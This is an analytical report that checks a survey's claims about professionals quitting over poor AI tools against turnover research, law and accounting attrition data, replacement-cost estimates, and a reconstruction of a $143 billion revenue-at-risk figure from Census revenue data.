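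Until somebody runs that test, the surveys support only the conclusion that both complaints exist, in unknown proportions. An employer that assumes its staff all want more AI could make things worse. If it required everyone to use AI daily and its staff answered like Resume Now's respondents, 33% would be pleased and 29% unhappy, including 9% who would consider leaving.

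## How often an intention to leave becomes a resignation

Thomson Reuters did not track whether the roughly 397 people considering a move left their jobs, but researchers have for decades studied whether other employees who intend to leave do so. In the standard design, they question employees, wait, and then find out who has left. Hom, Lee and colleagues trace this design to the 1960s in *One Hundred Years of Employee Turnover Theory and Research*.

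Studies usually report the link between planning to leave and leaving as a correlation. A correlation of 0 would mean that people who plan to leave are no more likely to go than anyone else, and a correlation of 1 would mean that they all go and everyone else stays.

### What turnover studies found

Steel and Ovalle (1984) averaged the results of published and unpublished studies in a meta-analysis and found a correlation of 0.50 between intentions to leave and departures. Job satisfaction was a weaker predictor, at 0.28. The 0.50 average is based on 33 correlations, according to Steel, Hendrix and Balogh (1990), in *Confounding effects of the turnover base rate on relations between time lag*. Tett and Meyer (1993), in *Job Satisfaction, Organizational Commitment, Turnover Intention, and Turnover*, drew on 155 studies and found a correlation of 0.45 for intentions. Hom and colleagues report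 that later meta-analyses by Griffeth, Hom and Gaertner (2000) and by Rubenstein and colleagues (2015) also found that intentions predict departures better than other measures do.

These averages are higher than the correlations in the original data because Tett and Meyer corrected for unreliable questionnaires and for the fact that leaving is a yes-or-no outcome, which limits how high a correlation can go. The corrected figure estimates how closely intention and departure would be linked if researchers could measure both perfectly. An employer's survey measures intention imperfectly, so the raw figure is more useful for predicting how many people will leave.

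| What researchers asked about | Samples | People | Raw correlation | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to leave, one question | 15 | 4,562 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Intention to leave, several questions | 6 | 1,034 | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| Intention mixed with thoughts of quitting or job hunting, several questions | 16 | 2,836 | 0.28 | 0.47 |

Thomson Reuters seems to have asked one question about leaving, so 0.24 is probably the closest match. The last row is also relevant, because "considering leaving" may be only a thought. Tett and Meyer found that measures including such thoughts predicted departures less well than measures of intention alone, but correlated more strongly with job satisfaction (−0.74 against −0.53, after correction). An employer who asks a vague question can therefore learn more about who is unhappy than about who will leave.

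Even 0.24 may be too high, because researchers are more likely to publish strong results than weak ones, and Tett and Meyer left out most unpublished work. Field, Bosco and Kepes rechecked seven recent meta-analyses in *How robust is our cumulative knowledge on turnover?* (2021) and found that publication bias often affected the results. About 95% of the averages they examined might be off by at least a fifth. If the true figure were a fifth lower than 0.24, it would be about 0.19.

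### Why the correlation varies

Part of the variation comes from how many people leave during the study. Suppose that 22 of 100 employees are considering leaving and five resign in the next three months. Even if all five come from the 22, the correlation is only 0.43, because the other 17 stayed. If all 22 had left and no one else had, it would be 1. Hom and colleagues describe early studies of job applications that compared equal numbers of leavers and stayers, which created an artificial quit rate of 50% and made predictions look more accurate than they were.

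A longer wait between the survey and the count of who has left allows more people to leave, which can raise the correlation between intention and resignation, but it also gives people more time to change their minds. Steel and Ovalle found that the length of the wait affected the result. Steel and colleagues later returned to that analysis because the effect of time is easily confused with that of the number leaving. The Thomson Reuters question covers two years, long enough for a promotion, a new boss or a recession to change many people's plans.

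The largest of these meta-analyses points to culture as another reason. *The Turnover Intention–Behaviour Link* (Wong and Cheng, 2020) combined 152 samples covering 216,093 employees in 18 countries. The link between intending to leave and leaving was stronger in countries with greater "power distance", where people accept large inequalities of power, and in more individualistic countries. A summary from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2021) names China and Malaysia as examples of countries with large imbalances in power. It suggests that employees there tend not to tell their superiors they are unhappy, so those who do say they want to leave may be more serious about it.

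Thomson Reuters combined responses from 62 countries into one percentage and has not published the figure by country. If accountants in one country mention leaving only once they have a job offer, while those in another mention it whenever their software frustrates them, the same 24% would lead to very different numbers of resignations.

Wong and Cheng also explain why people who sincerely intend to resign may not do so. Resigning may mean giving up a bonus, a pension or colleagues they like, and many people don't weigh these losses properly until they have to decide. Others leave without having planned to, and HKUST gives pregnancy and a spouse's relocation as examples of why. A lawyer who was happy with her firm's AI might still resign because her husband found a job in another city.

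Most accountants seem to take longer. Slack-Jorgensen (2026) reports in *How CPAs Experience Employee Turnover in Public Accounting* that many who left accounting firms had spent months considering it and had discussed it with coworkers or supervisors. Work-life balance was a primary factor. A two-year window still leaves time for this, since an accountant with no thought of leaving in April 2026 could start considering it a year later and still leave before April 2028.

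### Ordinary turnover in law and accounting

The number who resign also depends on how many people leave these professions in a normal year. The best figures for American law come from the NALP Foundation (2026), which studies legal careers. The 141 participating firms, nearly all in the United States, lost 4,442 associates in 2025 and hired 6,335. The average attrition rate was 19%, down from 20% in 2024. The average was 24% at firms with 100 or fewer lawyers and 16% to 18% at larger firms.

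If 19% of associates left each year, about 34% of the original group would leave within two years (1 − 0.81² ≈ 0.34). This is a rough estimate because longer-serving associates may leave at a different rate. Of the associates who left in 2025, 83% had been at their firm for less than five years. The figures also exclude partners, some of whom Thomson Reuters surveyed.

Not all of these associates chose to leave. Above the Law reports that firms classed 47% of the 2025 departures as unwanted and 27% as desired. If these percentages apply to all 4,442 departures, about 1,200 were desired and about 2,090 were unwanted. The unwanted departures would amount to about 9% of associates a year.

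Accountants leave less often. The 2025 edition of CPA Trendlines' *Rosenberg MAP* survey reports that American accounting firms lost an average of 11.1% of their professional staff a year, or about 21% over two years at a constant rate. In 2022 the annual figure was 18.8%, equivalent to about 34% over two years, so turnover fell by two-fifths during the years when accounting firms began using generative AI. The survey suggests that better retention strategies may explain the fall, though the end of the post-pandemic hiring boom probably contributed too.

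At tax and audit firms, 29% of professionals were considering leaving over AI within two years, or about 26% of everyone if that figure covers only people with a value gap. Either figure exceeds the 21% who would ordinarily leave American accounting firms for any reason in that time. If turnover stayed at that level, at least a fifth of the people considering a move would still be in their jobs two years later, even if nobody else left. At law firms, by contrast, an estimated 18% were considering a move, while 34% of associates left. Most of those associates must have left for other reasons or had no choice.

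Neither set of turnover data covers in-house departments, where Thomson Reuters found the highest share considering leaving within two years (30%). That figure is therefore the hardest to check against actual turnover.

### An illustration with 100 professionals

Suppose a law firm employs 100 professionals and 22 are considering leaving, the same share as in the full Thomson Reuters sample. If the firm's professionals leave at the rate associates did in 2025, 34 will be gone in two years. The correlation between intending to leave and leaving determines how many of those 34 were among the 22 considering it.

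Let a be the number considering leaving, b the number who leave and r the correlation. Then

people who consider leaving and do leave = ab/100 + r × √(a(100 − a)b(100 − b))/100

The first term is the number of departures expected by chance. If survey answers were unrelated to departures, 34% of the 22 people considering quitting would leave, or about seven. The second term adds more departures as the link gets stronger. With the raw correlation of 0.24, it adds about five, so 12 of the 22 leave. The remaining 22 departures come from the 78 people who weren't considering quitting.

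The table repeats the calculation with the corrected correlation of 0.40 and with the lower turnover at accounting firms. All results are illustrative.

| Turnover over two years | Correlation | Leave, of the 22 considering it | Leave, of the other 78 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 people (law firm associates) | 0 | 7 | 27 |
| 34 people (law firm associates) | 0.24 | 12 | 22 |
| 34 people (law firm associates) | 0.40 | 15 | 19 |
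| 21 people (accounting firm staff) | 0.24 | 9 | 12 |
| 21 people (accounting firm staff) | 0.40 | 11 | 10 |

At the associates' rate and a correlation of 0.24, someone considering leaving is about twice as likely to leave as someone who isn't (55% against 28%), so the survey answer does help predict who will go. But a managing partner who talked only to the 22 people considering leaving would miss most of those about to leave, and ten of the 22 were going to stay anyway.

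If the 22 had left at the same rate as their colleagues, about six would have gone instead of 12. The other six departures are associated with considering a move, whatever the reason for considering it. The equivalent figure at the accounting firm is about five.

The estimate of 12 is probably a little high. Many of the studies behind the correlation tried to exclude dismissed employees, but the 34 includes associates whose firms wanted them gone, and associates can usually predict a resignation better than a dismissal. The estimate isn't very sensitive to publication bias, since lowering the correlation to 0.19 would only reduce the 12 to 11.

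### Comparing one employer with another

*Does Turnover Intention Matter?* compared the percentage of employees who said they intended to leave each of 180 American federal agencies with the percentage who left. Different factors predicted the two rates. The study concludes that an agency's demographics and management practices may help managers anticipate turnover better than the share of employees who say they intend to leave.

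This is consistent with the research on individuals. For example, two agencies might each have 1,000 employees. At the first, 300 people intend to leave, but few other employers want their skills, so 10% of those 300 go, along with 3% of everyone else. At the second, only 150 intend to leave, but jobs are plentiful and many of their colleagues are close to retirement, so 30% of those 150 go, along with 8% of everyone else.

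The first agency loses 51 people and the second loses 113. At both, employees who say they will leave are more than three times as likely to go as the others. The first agency has less than half the turnover of the second, even though its employees are twice as likely to say they will leave.

A tax firm where 29% of staff are considering leaving may therefore lose fewer people than a law firm where 18% are. The study covers government agencies, whose employees often have pensions and job security that associates lack, so the mismatch between intentions and departures could be smaller at private firms. But Thomson Reuters ranks groups by intention to leave, and nobody has shown that this ranking matches their turnover.

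### How many associates left over AI

In its report on 2025, the NALP Foundation examined for the first time how AI affected associates' careers. According to *High numbers of law firm associates are departing within first five years* (Mach, 2026), less than 1% of the associates who left did so because of a "desire for support/training using AI tools", and less than 1% left to take jobs in AI or technology.

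If firms gave a reason for every departure, fewer than 45 of the 4,442 associates who left did so over AI support or training. Since 19% of all associates left during the year, that is fewer than two in every 1,000 associates.

The survey's figure for law firms is far higher. Of the law firm respondents with a value gap, 12% were considering leaving within 12 months, or about 11% of all law firm respondents. If only a quarter of them resigned because of AI, a firm of 100 would lose nearly three people a year for that reason. With 19 departures in total, AI would explain about one in seven, compared with less than one in 100 in the NALP figure.

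The NALP figure could be too low for two reasons. First, firms report the departures, and an associate who thinks the firm's technology is hopeless may say in the exit interview that a better opportunity came up. Second, the category is narrow. It might not cover an associate who leaves because a competitor has better software, since that associate wants tools rather than training. It would not cover one who leaves because AI has taken the interesting work or because the firm is using AI to justify hiring fewer people.

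Still, these problems would have to be very large to explain the difference. Even if firms had recorded only one in ten of the associates who left over AI, the true share would be below 10%, which is less than one in seven.

The two sources also cover different people and periods. NALP covers associates, while the survey's law firm group includes partners, who may have more say over technology and stronger views about it. The NALP departures happened in 2025, before the survey, and AI tools improved a great deal in between, so the NALP figures can't rule out a rise in AI-related departures in 2026 or 2027.

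Jennifer Mandery, NALP's vice president for research, told Mach that there might be a slight uptick in departures over AI support and training "a few years down the road". Above the Law predicts a bigger increase, arguing that associates will not accept firms that are slow to provide AI tools and training while using AI as a reason to staff fewer associates. The complaint is plausible, but no data support the forecast yet. Even if NALP's figure tripled to 3% of all departures, fewer than six in every 1,000 associates would leave over AI support and training each year.

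Firms mostly recorded familiar reasons for departures. Of the 32 associates who left the six Canadian firms in the study, 29% left after the firm decided their work was not good enough and 16% because they were not productive enough. Others went to work for a client, saw no clear path to promotion or wanted a better chance of becoming a partner, at 13% each. That is only about four people per reason, but Mandery said the reasons at American firms were very similar.

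About 42% of departing American associates became associates at other firms, and in-house jobs were the next most common move. Yet in the Thomson Reuters survey, 59% of corporate staff lacked professional-grade AI, a higher share than among professionals overall. If better AI tools were an important reason to change jobs, associates would be unlikely to go in-house. Many who make that move presumably accept worse software in exchange for shorter hours or steadier work.

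### Whether AI tools keep people in their jobs

Stated reasons for leaving are open to doubt, so a better test would compare departure rates among similar people with and without a good AI tool. In *Generative AI at Work*, first released in 2023, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond came close to this comparison outside the professions, following more than 5,000 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant made agents more productive, especially new and less skilled ones, and improved retention.

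That supports the general idea that useful AI can keep people in a job. But the assistant suggested replies during live customer chats, which made a stressful job easier for beginners who might otherwise have quit. Thomson Reuters is most worried about mid-career lawyers and accountants, who already know the work and may get more job offers because of their skill with AI.

A single law firm would struggle to tell from its own records whether a poor AI tool makes people leave. With 100 associates and a typical attrition rate of 19%, the number of departures could vary by chance from 11 to 27 in most years, so the partners couldn't detect two extra departures caused by the tool. Even if a firm with 1,000 associates gave a tool to a random half of them, the difference in annual turnover would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. Several large firms would need to pool their results,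 much as 66 companies did in the Microsoft Copilot experiment.

### The job market in late 2026

People who want to leave also need another job to go to. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reports that 2.1% of US employees quit their jobs in October 2026, slightly less than in September. Economists treat this quits rate as a sign of how confident workers are that they can find other work. The monthly numbers vary a good deal. Quits rose by 10.5% in September, from 3.04 million to 3.37 million, according to EconoTimes' *September JOLTS Data Show Quits Up 321,000 and Hires Up 131,000* (2026), before the rate slipped in October.

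Workers seem reluctant to give up a job they have. Hiring is steady rather than strong, at 3.4%, but layoffs are near historic lows, at 1% of jobs a month, so large-scale job cuts don't explain the reluctance. The share of workers who said they would quit over a compulsory return to the office fell sharply during 2025, which is also consistent with this reluctance.

The job market may be changing for professionals in particular. Irwin reports that the job openings rate reached 4.6% in October, the highest since May 2024. Finance and insurance added 162,000 openings, and professional and business services, which include law and accounting firms, added 108,000. The rate had fallen as low as 4% in December 2025, a few months before Thomson Reuters ran its survey. Some respondents may have been considering a move they had little chance of making at the time.

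If openings keep rising, more of the people considering leaving could resign. In accounting, for example, staff turnover was 18.8% in 2022, when the national openings rate peaked at 7.5%, and it fell as the market cooled. If turnover returned to that level, 34 in 100 staff would leave over two years instead of 21. With a correlation of 0.24 between intending to leave and leaving, about 12 of the 22 who were considering it would go instead of nine. Employers would see more resignations from people disappointed with AI even if disappointment had not increased.

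### Are senior leaders complacent?

Thomson Reuters found that almost half of senior leaders believe meaningful pressure on talent is at least three years away. LawNext reports this alongside the 24% of professionals who may quit, and CPA Practice Advisor's *How Falling Behind on AI Implementation Could Cost Firms Clients and Talent* contrasts it with what staff say, under the heading "Talent is leaving". The contrast implies that leaders have failed to notice a problem already under way.

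Those leaders could reasonably conclude from the turnover data that AI was not about to cause mass departures. They see resignations rather than survey answers, and in 2025 very few people at American law firms resigned over AI support or training. Associate attrition had fallen slightly, and accounting firms were keeping more of their staff than at any time since before the pandemic. Thomson Reuters itself writes near the end of its report that no single finding in it "describes a crisis" and that the talent risk is manageable on its own.

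Two leaders who expect the same number of resignations could also answer the question differently, because one might take "meaningful talent pressure" to mean losing a few good people and the other, being unable to staff an audit.

It is still hard to be confident about a period as long as three years. Resignations are a late signal because people may spend months deciding whether to leave, and a firm's records for 2025 reflect that year's tools and job market. A leader who wanted earlier warning could ask departing staff specifically about AI tools, training and workload, and count the answers each quarter.

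## The estimated cost in staff, training and clients

Thomson Reuters estimates that an employer pays $232,000 to replace each professional who leaves, but has not published how it calculated the figure. The company calls this an average on its European site, and Runyon repeats it as a cost "per employee". Neither page explains whether the company asked respondents what a departure costs, took the number from an earlier study or multiplied a typical salary by a standard percentage. The same figure covers law firm partners and junior tax staff in 62 countries, whose pay must differ widely.

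### What goes into a replacement cost

Most estimates start with direct expenses, such as advertising the job, paying a recruiter and training the new hire. They then add the cost of work left undone while the post is empty, the hours managers spend on interviews, and the months the new hire takes to reach full speed. INSIDE Public Accounting's *Talent Is the Constraint* lists recruiting, onboarding, lost productivity and leadership time as the main costs for accounting firms, but gives no dollar figures.

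The indirect costs of replacing an employee can be as large as the direct ones. *Improving U.S. labor standards and the quality of jobs* (Bahn and Sanchez Cumming, 2020) describes a study of American supermarkets in which replacing a cashier cost $736 in direct expenses. Indirect losses, such as paperwork errors and customers who left because the service got worse, brought the total to $1,550.

At a law firm, the largest hidden cost is probably unbilled work. Suppose an associate earning $200,000 a year resigns and the post stays empty for three months, during which the associate would have billed 400 hours. The table uses the $600 hourly rate from the contract review, and the other amounts are invented.

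| Item | Nobody covers the work | Colleagues cover all of it |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiter's fee, at 25% of salary | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 40 hours that lawyers spend on interviews instead of billing | $24,000 | $24,000 |
| 400 unbilled hours during the vacancy | $240,000 | $0 |
| Salary the firm saves during the vacancy | −$50,000 | −$50,000 |
| 100 hours the firm writes off while the new associate learns | $60,000 | $60,000 |
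| Total | $324,000 | $84,000 |

This one resignation could cost between $84,000 and $324,000, depending on how much spare time the other associates have. It would cost $232,000 if they covered a little under 40% of the missing hours. AI could make it easier to cover those hours, since it freed six of the associate's ten hours in the contract review. A firm with many freed hours and too little paid work to fill them might lose very little from a vacancy.

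Kuhn and Yu, economists who studied turnover in retail teams, found that only 25% of departures left a team short-staffed. A 10% rise in turnover cost the employer about as much as a 0.6% pay rise, even counting the time colleagues spent recruiting and the drop in morale when someone announced they were leaving. Replacing a tax specialist is surely harder than replacing a sales assistant. But Kuhn and Yu warn that reliable estimates of turnover costs are scarce for employers generally, so the $232,000 figure is best treated as an estimate.

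### Comparing the $232,000 with other estimates

Bahn and Sanchez Cumming pooled 31 case studies from several industries and found that replacing a worker cost 39.6% of the job's annual pay on average. The median was 23.5%, because a few expensive occupations raised the average. The industries they list don't include law. Physicians may be the closest comparison to lawyers, since they also train for years and bring in revenue directly. One American medical center spent an estimated 97% of a physician's annual pay on each replacement, excluding overtime and lost productivity.

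Estimates of turnover costs for accountants vary widely. CPA Trendlines' *The Cost of Staff Turnover* (2010) puts the cost at $32,500 for a midsize firm with an average salary of $60,000. The figure is an illustration by two writers from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, who described their assumptions as conservative. Rosenberg (2016) wrote in *The 12 Reasons Your Staff Hates Your Firm* that almost all estimates fall between 1 and 1.5 times annual compensation. Thomson Reuters' own *4 ways to elevate your accounting firm's talent* puts the average cost at about 50% of salary, rising to as much as 150% for a supervisor.

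The last column of the table shows how much a person would have to earn for each percentage to produce a cost of $232,000.

| Estimate | Share of annual pay | Pay at which the cost is $232,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Bahn and Sanchez Cumming, average of 31 case studies | 39.6% | $586,000 |
| Thomson Reuters, accounting firm employee | 50% | $464,000 |
| CPA Trendlines, midsize accounting firm | 54% | $428,000 |
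| Bahn and Sanchez Cumming, physicians | 97% | $238,000 |
| Rosenberg, accounting firm employee | 100% to 150% | $155,000 to $232,000 |
| Thomson Reuters, accounting firm supervisor | up to 150% | $155,000 or more |

By most of these estimates, $232,000 is too high for an ordinary accountant, though it could be right for a well-paid manager.

Estimates for lawyers are higher. *Why Associates Leave and How You Can Get Them to Stay* (Cohen, 2017) put the cost of losing an associate at $200,000 to $500,000, including recruitment, training, administration and being short-staffed. Cohen quoted the range alongside results from a NALP Foundation survey, but ABA Journal's *Work quality is the No. 1 reason associates leave* attributes it to Cohen and a fellow legal recruiter. Snavely, one of Thomson Reuters' own consultants, wrote in *Looking beyond increasing compensation to retain associates* (2022)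 that losing one associate costs "upwards of $400,000", also without giving a method.

The $232,000 estimate is therefore believable for an American associate, and perhaps a little low. But it is an average across professions, and few employers may have costs close to it. For example, if replacing someone at a law firm cost $400,000 and replacing anyone else cost $115,000, the average for the survey's mix of respondents would be $232,000. A law firm that relied on that average would underestimate its costs by more than 40%, while an accounting firm's estimate would be about twice its actual costs.

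### Two years at a firm of 100

The total cost depends more on how many people leave because of AI than on the cost of replacing each one. Suppose a law firm has 100 professionals and, as in the whole sample, 22% are considering leaving within two years. If all 22 left, replacing them at $232,000 each would cost about $5.1 million.

The turnover records suggest a much smaller bill. If 19% of professionals leave each year, as associates did in 2025, and the firm fills every vacancy, it will have 38 departures in two years. (The earlier estimate of 34 counted only people who were there at the start.) According to the NALP Foundation, less than 1% of departing associates left over AI support or training. At that rate, the firm would lose less than 0.38 of a person over two years, or at most one person about every five years, and the AI-related bill for the two years would be under $90,000.

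| Assumption | Departures over AI in two years | Cost at $232,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone considering leaving goes | 22 | $5.1 million |
| 12 of the 22 go, all because of AI | 12 | $2.8 million |
| Only the extra departures among the 22 are because of AI | 6 | $1.4 million |
| NALP's share of departures over AI support or training | fewer than 0.4 | under $90,000 |

The middle rows come from the earlier illustration, in which 12 of the 22 left, about six more than would have left at their colleagues' rate. The $1.4 million estimate still assumes that AI caused all six extra departures, although pay or long hours could explain some of them. The last row is probably too low, because NALP's category is narrow. The true cost for most firms is likely between the last two rows, and nearer the last unless AI-related departures have risen sharply since 2025.

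The highest estimate is at least 57 times the lowest, and only the number of departures differs between them. Published replacement costs range from $32,500 to $500,000, a factor of about 15.

A firm calculating what poor AI costs it should count only departures that would not otherwise have happened. A lawyer who moves because of her husband's job might also complain about the research software when she leaves, but the firm should exclude the cost of replacing her because better software would not have kept her. It should include the full cost of replacing a colleague who would have stayed for ten more years with decent tools. If a third lawyer leaves over the software in 2027 but had planned to go in 2028 anyway, the firm mainly pays the replacement cost a year early.

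Many associates would have been thinking of leaving with or without AI. Snavely reports that 46% of new associates in a 2022 survey of more than 1,500 were seriously considering moving to another firm. Law firms had not yet adopted generative AI, and those likely to leave named pay as the biggest influence.

Replacing all 38 people who leave in two years, for any reason, would cost the firm $8.8 million. Reducing ordinary turnover by a tenth would save the firm about $880,000, nearly ten times the most it could save by preventing every departure in NALP's AI category.

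### How long juniors take to develop judgment

Thomson Reuters argues that when experienced people leave, juniors also lose the colleagues who would have taught them. In the survey, 71% of professionals said early-career staff need structured support from experienced peers to build the skills that AI may displace. Respondents were concerned about AI's effect on independent judgment (48%), learning through experience (45%) and the quality of mentoring (28%).

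The 71% would be more informative if the company had asked the same question before AI became common, since most lawyers would probably always have said that beginners need help from experienced colleagues. The loss of a mentor can also be temporary, because a departing tax manager's replacement can teach juniors too, and the manager may be training another employer's staff.

Legal professionals expect AI to add 1.7 years to the time a junior takes to develop trusted judgment, while tax professionals expect it to cut that time by 1.0 year. Thomson Reuters doesn't explain the difference. It may arise because tax juniors can often check an answer against a rule or a calculation, while young lawyers have to learn which risks matter by reading many contracts. Tax firms also struggle to find enough qualified recruits, so they may be more inclined to hope that AI will make juniors useful sooner.

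Neither figure comes with a baseline. If lawyers usually need four years to develop trusted judgment, 1.7 more years is an increase of over 40%, but if they need ten, it is only 17%. An average also doesn't show how much the answers vary. Some lawyers may expect a five-year delay and others none.

The company doesn't estimate what a delay would cost. In a hypothetical case, a partner spends two extra hours a week checking a junior associate's work for 1.7 years. At 48 working weeks a year, that is about 163 hours, worth about $98,000 at $600 an hour. The firm loses that money only if the partner could have billed the time. It might also pay for the extra supervision and then lose the associate to a competitor, since most associates who left in 2025 had been at their firm for less than five years.

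Experiments give some idea of whether these expectations are realistic. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues had nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students practise mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, a tutoring version that offered hints designed with teachers, or no AI. Students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than those without AI, and students with the tutor did 127% better. On a later exam without AI, the ordinary chatbot group scored 17% lower than students who had practised without it, while the tutor group scored about the same as those students.

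*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a similar problem among working adults. In the study, 52 software developers completed tasks with an unfamiliar programming library, some with an AI assistant and some without. The AI group averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others, and did not finish the tasks significantly faster. Developers who asked the assistant to explain things tended to score better than those who let it write the code. This is weaker evidence, because the developers chose how to use the assistant, and the more curious ones might have learned more anyway.

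Workers can also learn from using AI. In the customer-support study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, agents who had worked with an AI assistant remained more productive during its outages than they had been before they got it, especially if they had followed its suggestions closely. They had apparently learned from repeatedly seeing good replies.

The results are compatible if people learn more from AI when they still have to think about the problem themselves. The support agents had to decide whether each suggestion fitted the conversation, while a student could copy an answer without understanding it. Likewise, an associate who asks AI to review a supply agreement and skims the result may learn little about contracts. An associate who first lists the dangerous clauses, then compares their list with the AI's review, could learn more than a junior who waits a week for a partner's comments.

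These experiments support the worry that AI can slow learning, but they can't confirm a delay of 1.7 years. The mathematics and programming studies tested people soon after they practised, and none of the three followed lawyers or accountants for the years it takes to develop professional judgment.

### What clients say they want

For professional firms, lost clients could cost far more than staff turnover. Among corporate clients in the survey, 78% said it was very important or essential that their providers use AI to improve quality, but only 6% said most or all of their providers do. 32% have reconsidered their relationships with firms they think are falling behind, or plan to within 12 months.

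The 6% is the share of clients who report improvements from most of their providers, so the share of firms that deliver could be higher. A client with three law firms, only one of which is excellent with AI, wouldn't be counted. If every client used three firms and 15% of all firms delivered, about 6% of clients would have at least two that did (3 × 0.15² × 0.85 + 0.15³ ≈ 0.06). Clients may also miss improvements, because most don't know whether their outside law firms use AI.

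If all 404 corporate respondents answered as clients, the 32% is about 129 people. A third of them, or about 43 people in an unknown mix of countries, estimated that more than $1 million of annual work was at risk.

### Where the $143 billion comes from

In its press release, Thomson Reuters warned that up to $143 billion in client revenue was at risk in the United States. LawNext described the figure as an extrapolation. The only published description of the method is a note for journalists, which says the company applied the survey results to the American legal and accounting markets. The note doesn't give the size of either market.

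Thomson Reuters has not published its calculation of the $143 billion. Dividing that figure by 0.32, the share of clients reconsidering a provider, gives about $447 billion, which suggests that the company multiplied this share by the entire revenue of some market. It seems not to have used the finding that a third of these clients had more than $1 million at risk, because the market would then have to be worth about $1.34 trillion.

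Official revenue data offer a way to test this. The quarterly figures in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Total Revenue for 5411*, which covers legal services, add up to $447.4 billion for 2025. Those in the Bureau's *Total Revenue for 5412*, which covers accounting, tax preparation, bookkeeping and payroll, add up to $219.9 billion. Business clients provided $294.9 billion of the legal revenue, according to the Bureau's *Revenue from Businesses for 5411*.

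| Market | Revenue in 2025 | 32% of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Legal services, all clients | $447.4 billion | $143.2 billion |
| Legal services, business clients only | $294.9 billion | $94.4 billion |
| Legal and accounting services, all clients | $667.2 billion | $213.5 billion |

The total for legal services almost exactly matches the published estimate of $143 billion. If the company used that total, it left out accounting, although its press release refers to both professions. It also included fees from people buying a house or getting divorced, whose views a survey of corporate clients can't represent.

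The match could be a coincidence. Thomson Reuters might have added businesses' $294.9 billion in legal spending to about $152 billion in accounting spending, which would also make $447 billion. Businesses would then have to supply 69% of the revenue in the Census Bureau's accounting category, which is plausible. That calculation would fit the press release better and would rightly exclude households.

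The estimate's precision is misleading. The company's European page gives the share of clients who will reconsider as 31% instead of 32%, and that one-point difference changes the estimate by about $4.5 billion. Even if the 404 corporate respondents were a random sample of American clients, the margin of error would be about $20 billion in either direction.

### Why 32% of clients is not 32% of revenue

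Clients spend very different amounts, so the share of clients reconsidering a firm can differ greatly from the share of revenue at stake. Suppose a firm earns $100 million a year from 100 clients. Ten large clients pay $5.5 million each, and 90 small ones pay $500,000 each. If 32 clients reconsider the relationship, the revenue at stake is $16 million if all of them are small, but $66 million if they include all ten large ones. The survey's corporate respondents skew towards large companies, but Thomson Reuters has not reported whether the larger ones were more likely to reconsider.

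A client may also be unhappy with only one of its providers. If the manufacturer in the contract example divides its legal work equally among five firms and reconsiders one of them, only a fifth of its legal spending is at risk. Multiplying 32% by the whole market counts all of that spending as at risk.

The survey's 32% includes clients who have already reconsidered a firm, and some of them may have decided to stay. The manufacturer might ask for bids, find that other firms are no better with AI and keep the firm it has. Its law firm could still lose revenue if it had to offer a discount to keep the client. Cutting the price of a contract review from $6,000 to $4,500, for instance, would reduce the firm's revenue from that work by a quarter.

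The next table shows how much the estimate shrinks under more cautious assumptions. It uses the simpler reconstruction, based on legal services alone, and the one-in-five and one-in-four shares are hypothetical.

| Assumption | Revenue |
|---|---|
| 32% of all American legal revenue | $143 billion |
| Only business clients count | $94 billion |
| Each client reconsiders one of five equally paid firms | $19 billion |
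| One in four of those firms loses the work | $4.7 billion |

Even $4.7 billion a year would matter a great deal to the firms that lost it. A firm that depends on one dissatisfied client could be in serious trouble whatever the national total. Such a firm would learn far more by asking its ten largest clients what they think of its AI than from any national estimate.

Most of that money would probably stay within the profession. If the manufacturer moves $1 million of work from one law firm to another, total legal revenue is unchanged. The profession loses revenue only when clients take work in-house, pay lower prices or stop buying the service. Thomson Reuters therefore has a reasonable argument that individual firms should worry about competitors, but "$143 billion at risk" sounds like a loss to the whole industry.

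The Census Bureau data don't yet show such a loss. Revenue from business clients grew by 10.7% in 2025, though growth slowed to 6.6% year over year in the first quarter of 2026. Since large firms had been raising their rates by about 7% a year, businesses may by then have been buying roughly the same amount of legal work at higher prices. One quarter is too short a period to tell whether they were starting to do more of it themselves, and because the data cover the whole industry, they don't show which firms were losing clients to competitors.

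## What employers can do and whether it works

Thomson Reuters advises employers to choose a direction for AI, show each person what it means for their job, and then manage the change in five steps. The direction can be Elevate (using the time AI saves for deeper work), Scale (using it for more work) or Reimagine (using it for a new kind of service). The company says choosing deliberately matters more than which direction an organisation picks.

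Respondents disagreed about whether an organisation has to pick just one approach. A law firm leader in Australia would choose Reimagine for commercial lawyers, Scale for property lawyers, who handle many similar transactions, and Elevate for the mergers team. A director at a German tax and audit firm thought that attempting all three at once "just guarantees operational chaos". The Australian leader's plan seems more practical for a large firm, whose departments already sell different services at different prices. Combining approaches would be harder in a firm of ten, where the same people and software serve every client.

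### One associate and the five steps

The five steps are awareness, desire, knowledge, ability and reinforcement. They form the ADKAR framework, which the management consultant Jeff Hiatt set out in 2006. For example, the steps could apply to a senior associate at the law firm that reviews the manufacturer's supply agreements, where the partners have chosen Elevate.

Awareness means that the senior associate knows what will change in her own work, which she would not learn from a memo about the firm's commitment to innovation. Thomson Reuters suggests that on this path a senior associate would spend more time interpreting AI output and advising clients on complex issues. The partners might tell her that AI will read every supply agreement first, that she will check its work, and that she should use the hours saved to advise clients on negotiation. If they had chosen Reimagine, she might be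 designing the workflow or overseeing the technology instead.

Desire means the associate wants the change to succeed, even if she would have chosen another direction. Thomson Reuters recommends that leaders explain their reasons and admit the drawbacks, such as losing clients who mainly want a low price. It also says direct managers and colleagues influence people far more than formal announcements. She will probably learn more from watching her partner use AI on a difficult contract than from a speech by the chief executive.

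Knowing how to use an AI tool includes knowing when to trust it, when to check it and when to overrule it. Thomson Reuters argues that most training covers only what the software does. It proposes supervised practice instead, in which an associate and an experienced lawyer review the same AI output and compare what they would change.

Her ability to do all this on an ordinary working day depends on having an approved tool that can handle a long agreement and enough time to practise before a client is waiting. The partner may also have to stop saving all contract reviews for Thursday afternoon.

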